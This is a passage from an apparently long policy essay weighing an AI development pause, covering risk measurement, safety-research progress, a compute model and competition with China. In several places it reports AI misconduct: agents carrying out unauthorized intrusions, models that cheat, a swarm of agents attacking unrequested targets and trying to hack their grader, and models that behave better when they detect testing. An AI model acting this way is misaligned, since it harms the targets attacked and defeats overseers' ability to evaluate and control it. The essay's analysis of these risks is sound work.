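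Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Compute is probably the easiest of these to check, since chips are physical and expensive, but oversight is the most directly related to the danger.

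Current evaluations are best at showing what a model can't yet do. If a model fails every step of a cyberattack even with plenty of help, a regulator has good reason to think it won't carry one out next week. Such evidence is becoming scarcer as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models can now do tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Once a model is able to do something dangerous, a regulator needs evidence about whether it will, which tests of ability don't provide.

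For AI, the equivalent of core damage frequency would be an estimated probability of losing control. Engineers can calculate a reactor's figure because they know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has failure rates for a model's goals. A model, unlike a valve, may also detect that it is being tested and behave better. Gan uses risk judgments that range from 25% to 75% for the same period of development. A legal limit of, say, 1% would mean little when estimates are that far apart.

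A real performance standard looks possible for harms that already happen. Parrack reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents. A regulator could limit the number of unauthorized intrusions per million hours of agent work and let companies choose how to prevent them. This would be the closest equivalent to a limit on sonic booms. But a low rate of small incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, just as engineers could learn little from the sodium fires at Russia's BN-600 about how often its core would melt.

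Companies would also be counting their own incidents and could report them selectively, as Chubu Electric did when it submitted only 20 of 2,000 earthquake waves. Embedded evaluators are the best available remedy because they could examine all the data, including what a company leaves out, but the arrangement is still immature. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, saying it was removing what might help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

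### Whether safety research can progress in a pause

Reactor designers kept improving their designs through three decades without American orders. The most important dispute about a pause is whether AI safety researchers could do something similar, because a delay that produces no safety work only postpones the danger.

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a pause would hold back alignment research. Researchers improve alignment by trying ideas on real models and seeing what goes wrong, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She cited the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general AI system to study and instead wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. In her view, little of that work has proved useful and some of it was misleading.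 She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

Three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive agreed with her about 2023 but drew a different conclusion about the present. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, in his comparison, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act in the world, and they cheat and attack computer systems. He calls them an almost endless gold mine for researchers. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

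The two disagree mostly because they are talking about different models. During Belrose's winter, researchers had no suitable model to study, but a pause that began now would leave them with a very good one. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Researchers can investigate behavior like this for a long time without training anything stronger.

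Amodei's argument also has a weakness. If the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn from them about those of 2026, the models of 2026 may be too simple for them to learn about those of 2029. Studying current models helps only as far as stronger models fail for the same reasons. Amodei also has an interest in the timing. By his reasoning, Anthropic can be excused for continuing in 2023, and the race should slow now that the company is among the leaders. That doesn't make him wrong, and what models can do has changed since 2023.

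While gene therapy trials were halted, researchers could work out how the old vectors caused leukemia, but they could show that the new ones were safer only by treating more patients. Similarly, AI researchers could probably find the causes of many failures during a pause and build fixes, but they could not confirm that the fixes work on stronger models until someone trained one. If a long pause were followed by small, approved steps rather than a jump in capability, researchers could test their fixes on each stronger model before anyone trained the next.

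The effects of a pause also depend on what it forbids. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human experts are few and slow. That requires access to strong models and a lot of compute to run them. A rule that stops only large training runs would leave both in place. A rule that also bans research would leave less of an overhang but could stop much of the alignment work.

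### A model of compute for safety

Gan asks how much a developer could gain by giving safety research more compute without slowing down. In his model, a laboratory spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. As in his model of pauses, the laboratory takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms top experts.

The danger at any moment depends on how capable the model is and how fast capability is rising. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger by e^−S, so adding about 0.7 to S halves all later danger. The danger summed over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H, so an H of about 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

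A regulator then lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during those 18 months. The table shows what that loss achieves if every capability still arrives on its original date.

| Compute for safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the midpoint of capability | 51% |

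Starting early works better because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and compute is scarcer. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best plan lowers it to 14%. Letting the laboratory also slow its capability research improves the 51% by less than one percentage point.

The two headline results differ only in their starting assumption. H falls by nearly half in each, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The size of that fall depends largely on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. He sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a judgment he takes from the AI Futures Project's example. This assumes that a year of safety work at the ordinary 5% share removes nearly two-thirds of all later danger. If safety research were a tenth as productive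 and the starting risk were still 75%, a rough calculation suggests that the same plan would lower the risk only to about 73%.

The model also assumes that a regulator can see and enforce how the laboratory uses its chips, that in the main case safety work doesn't make models more capable, and that the danger ends when the laboratory reaches the final level. It represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on any delay. Gan calls the results a conditional scenario, not estimates.

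So the model can show what follows from a set of beliefs, but not whether a pause would save the world. It implies that people who think safety research is very productive should want much more compute for it immediately, with or without a pause. There seems to be room for that, since safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, according to figures that Gan cites. The number that matters most in the model is how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

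### Rivals who do not stop

In several of the earlier cases, countries that held back benefited because others carried on. Argentina showed that a simple test for edited crops could work, and China ran AP1000 reactors before Georgia did. Most of the risk stayed with the country that took it. Rivals would probably carry on during an AI pause too, but this would be harmful, because the danger from a system that escaped human control would not stay in one country. A rival's progress could cause the disaster that the pause was meant to prevent.

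How much room the United States has to pause depends on whether its lead over China is measured in months or chips. In months, the lead is short. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, scored 162 on Epoch AI's capability index when it came out in October, a level an American model had first passed six months earlier. Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months in early December, using different tests, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. All of these figures come from a period when companies in both countries were improving their models. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones might need longer than that to catch up, because some of their progress may come from training on the outputs of American models.

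The American lead in chips is much larger. Parrack, writing for Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By these estimates, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's pace with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. He adds that a steadier pace may not slow research much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

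This is a good argument for pacing but a weaker one for a halt, because chips don't keep anyone ahead if they aren't used for research. They would help after the halt, when American companies could use the compute overhang that critics fear to recover their lead. The argument fails in both cases if China can steal the models. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if that happens and says the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves from a hostile state. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, tighter security, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

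Better algorithms could offset even a large advantage in chips. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If the compute needed instead falls sixfold a year, as a more recent estimate suggests, the project with a tenth would need only about 15 months, though a project with few chips for experiments probably couldn't improve that fast. Carlsmith thinks controls on compute could hold for at least a few years but doubts they could last for decades.

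Rivals might also choose to stop. Carlsmith thinks AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to race if the rival races, but if it holds back, racing raises your own risk from 10% to 50%, so you have a strong reason to hold back too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends partly on what each side expects. Mutual restraint works only if both governments believe the risk is real.

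A single company could test those expectations. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one company stops frontier training, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Little would build up during such a pause if it failed quickly. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and Irving concedes that companies rarely act on such evidence.

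### When restraint helps and how it goes wrong

Carlsmith generally judges a delay by how fast the danger falls during it. He assumes that people alive now have a yearly risk of death of about 0.75%, and that the yearly risk of something other than AI ending civilization is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a further year of delay would need to lower the risk from misaligned AI by only somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks the first few years would easily achieve that, because researchers would solve the easier problems first, but later years might not.

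The same test is a reason not to demand formal proof of safety, or near-complete agreement among experts, before development resumes. If another year of waiting hardly reduces the danger, the restraint should loosen even though some danger remains. Japan's long shutdown is a warning, because it probably did more harm than it prevented.

He worries most that enforcing a pause worldwide could concentrate power. Governments might merge AI development into one project or rely on one country's military dominance, and whoever ran that project could abuse their power. Controls on algorithms would need more intrusive surveillance than controls on chips. Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states, and badly run restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He also lists overhang as a danger, but well below these.

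None of the earlier restraints risked concentrating power on this scale. A regulator doesn't acquire a reactor by keeping one shut, but an international project that stops everyone else from developing AI might end up with the only advanced AI. Carlsmith is much less worried about national regulators that approve models without building them, which is one more reason to set up a licensing body before anyone needs it.
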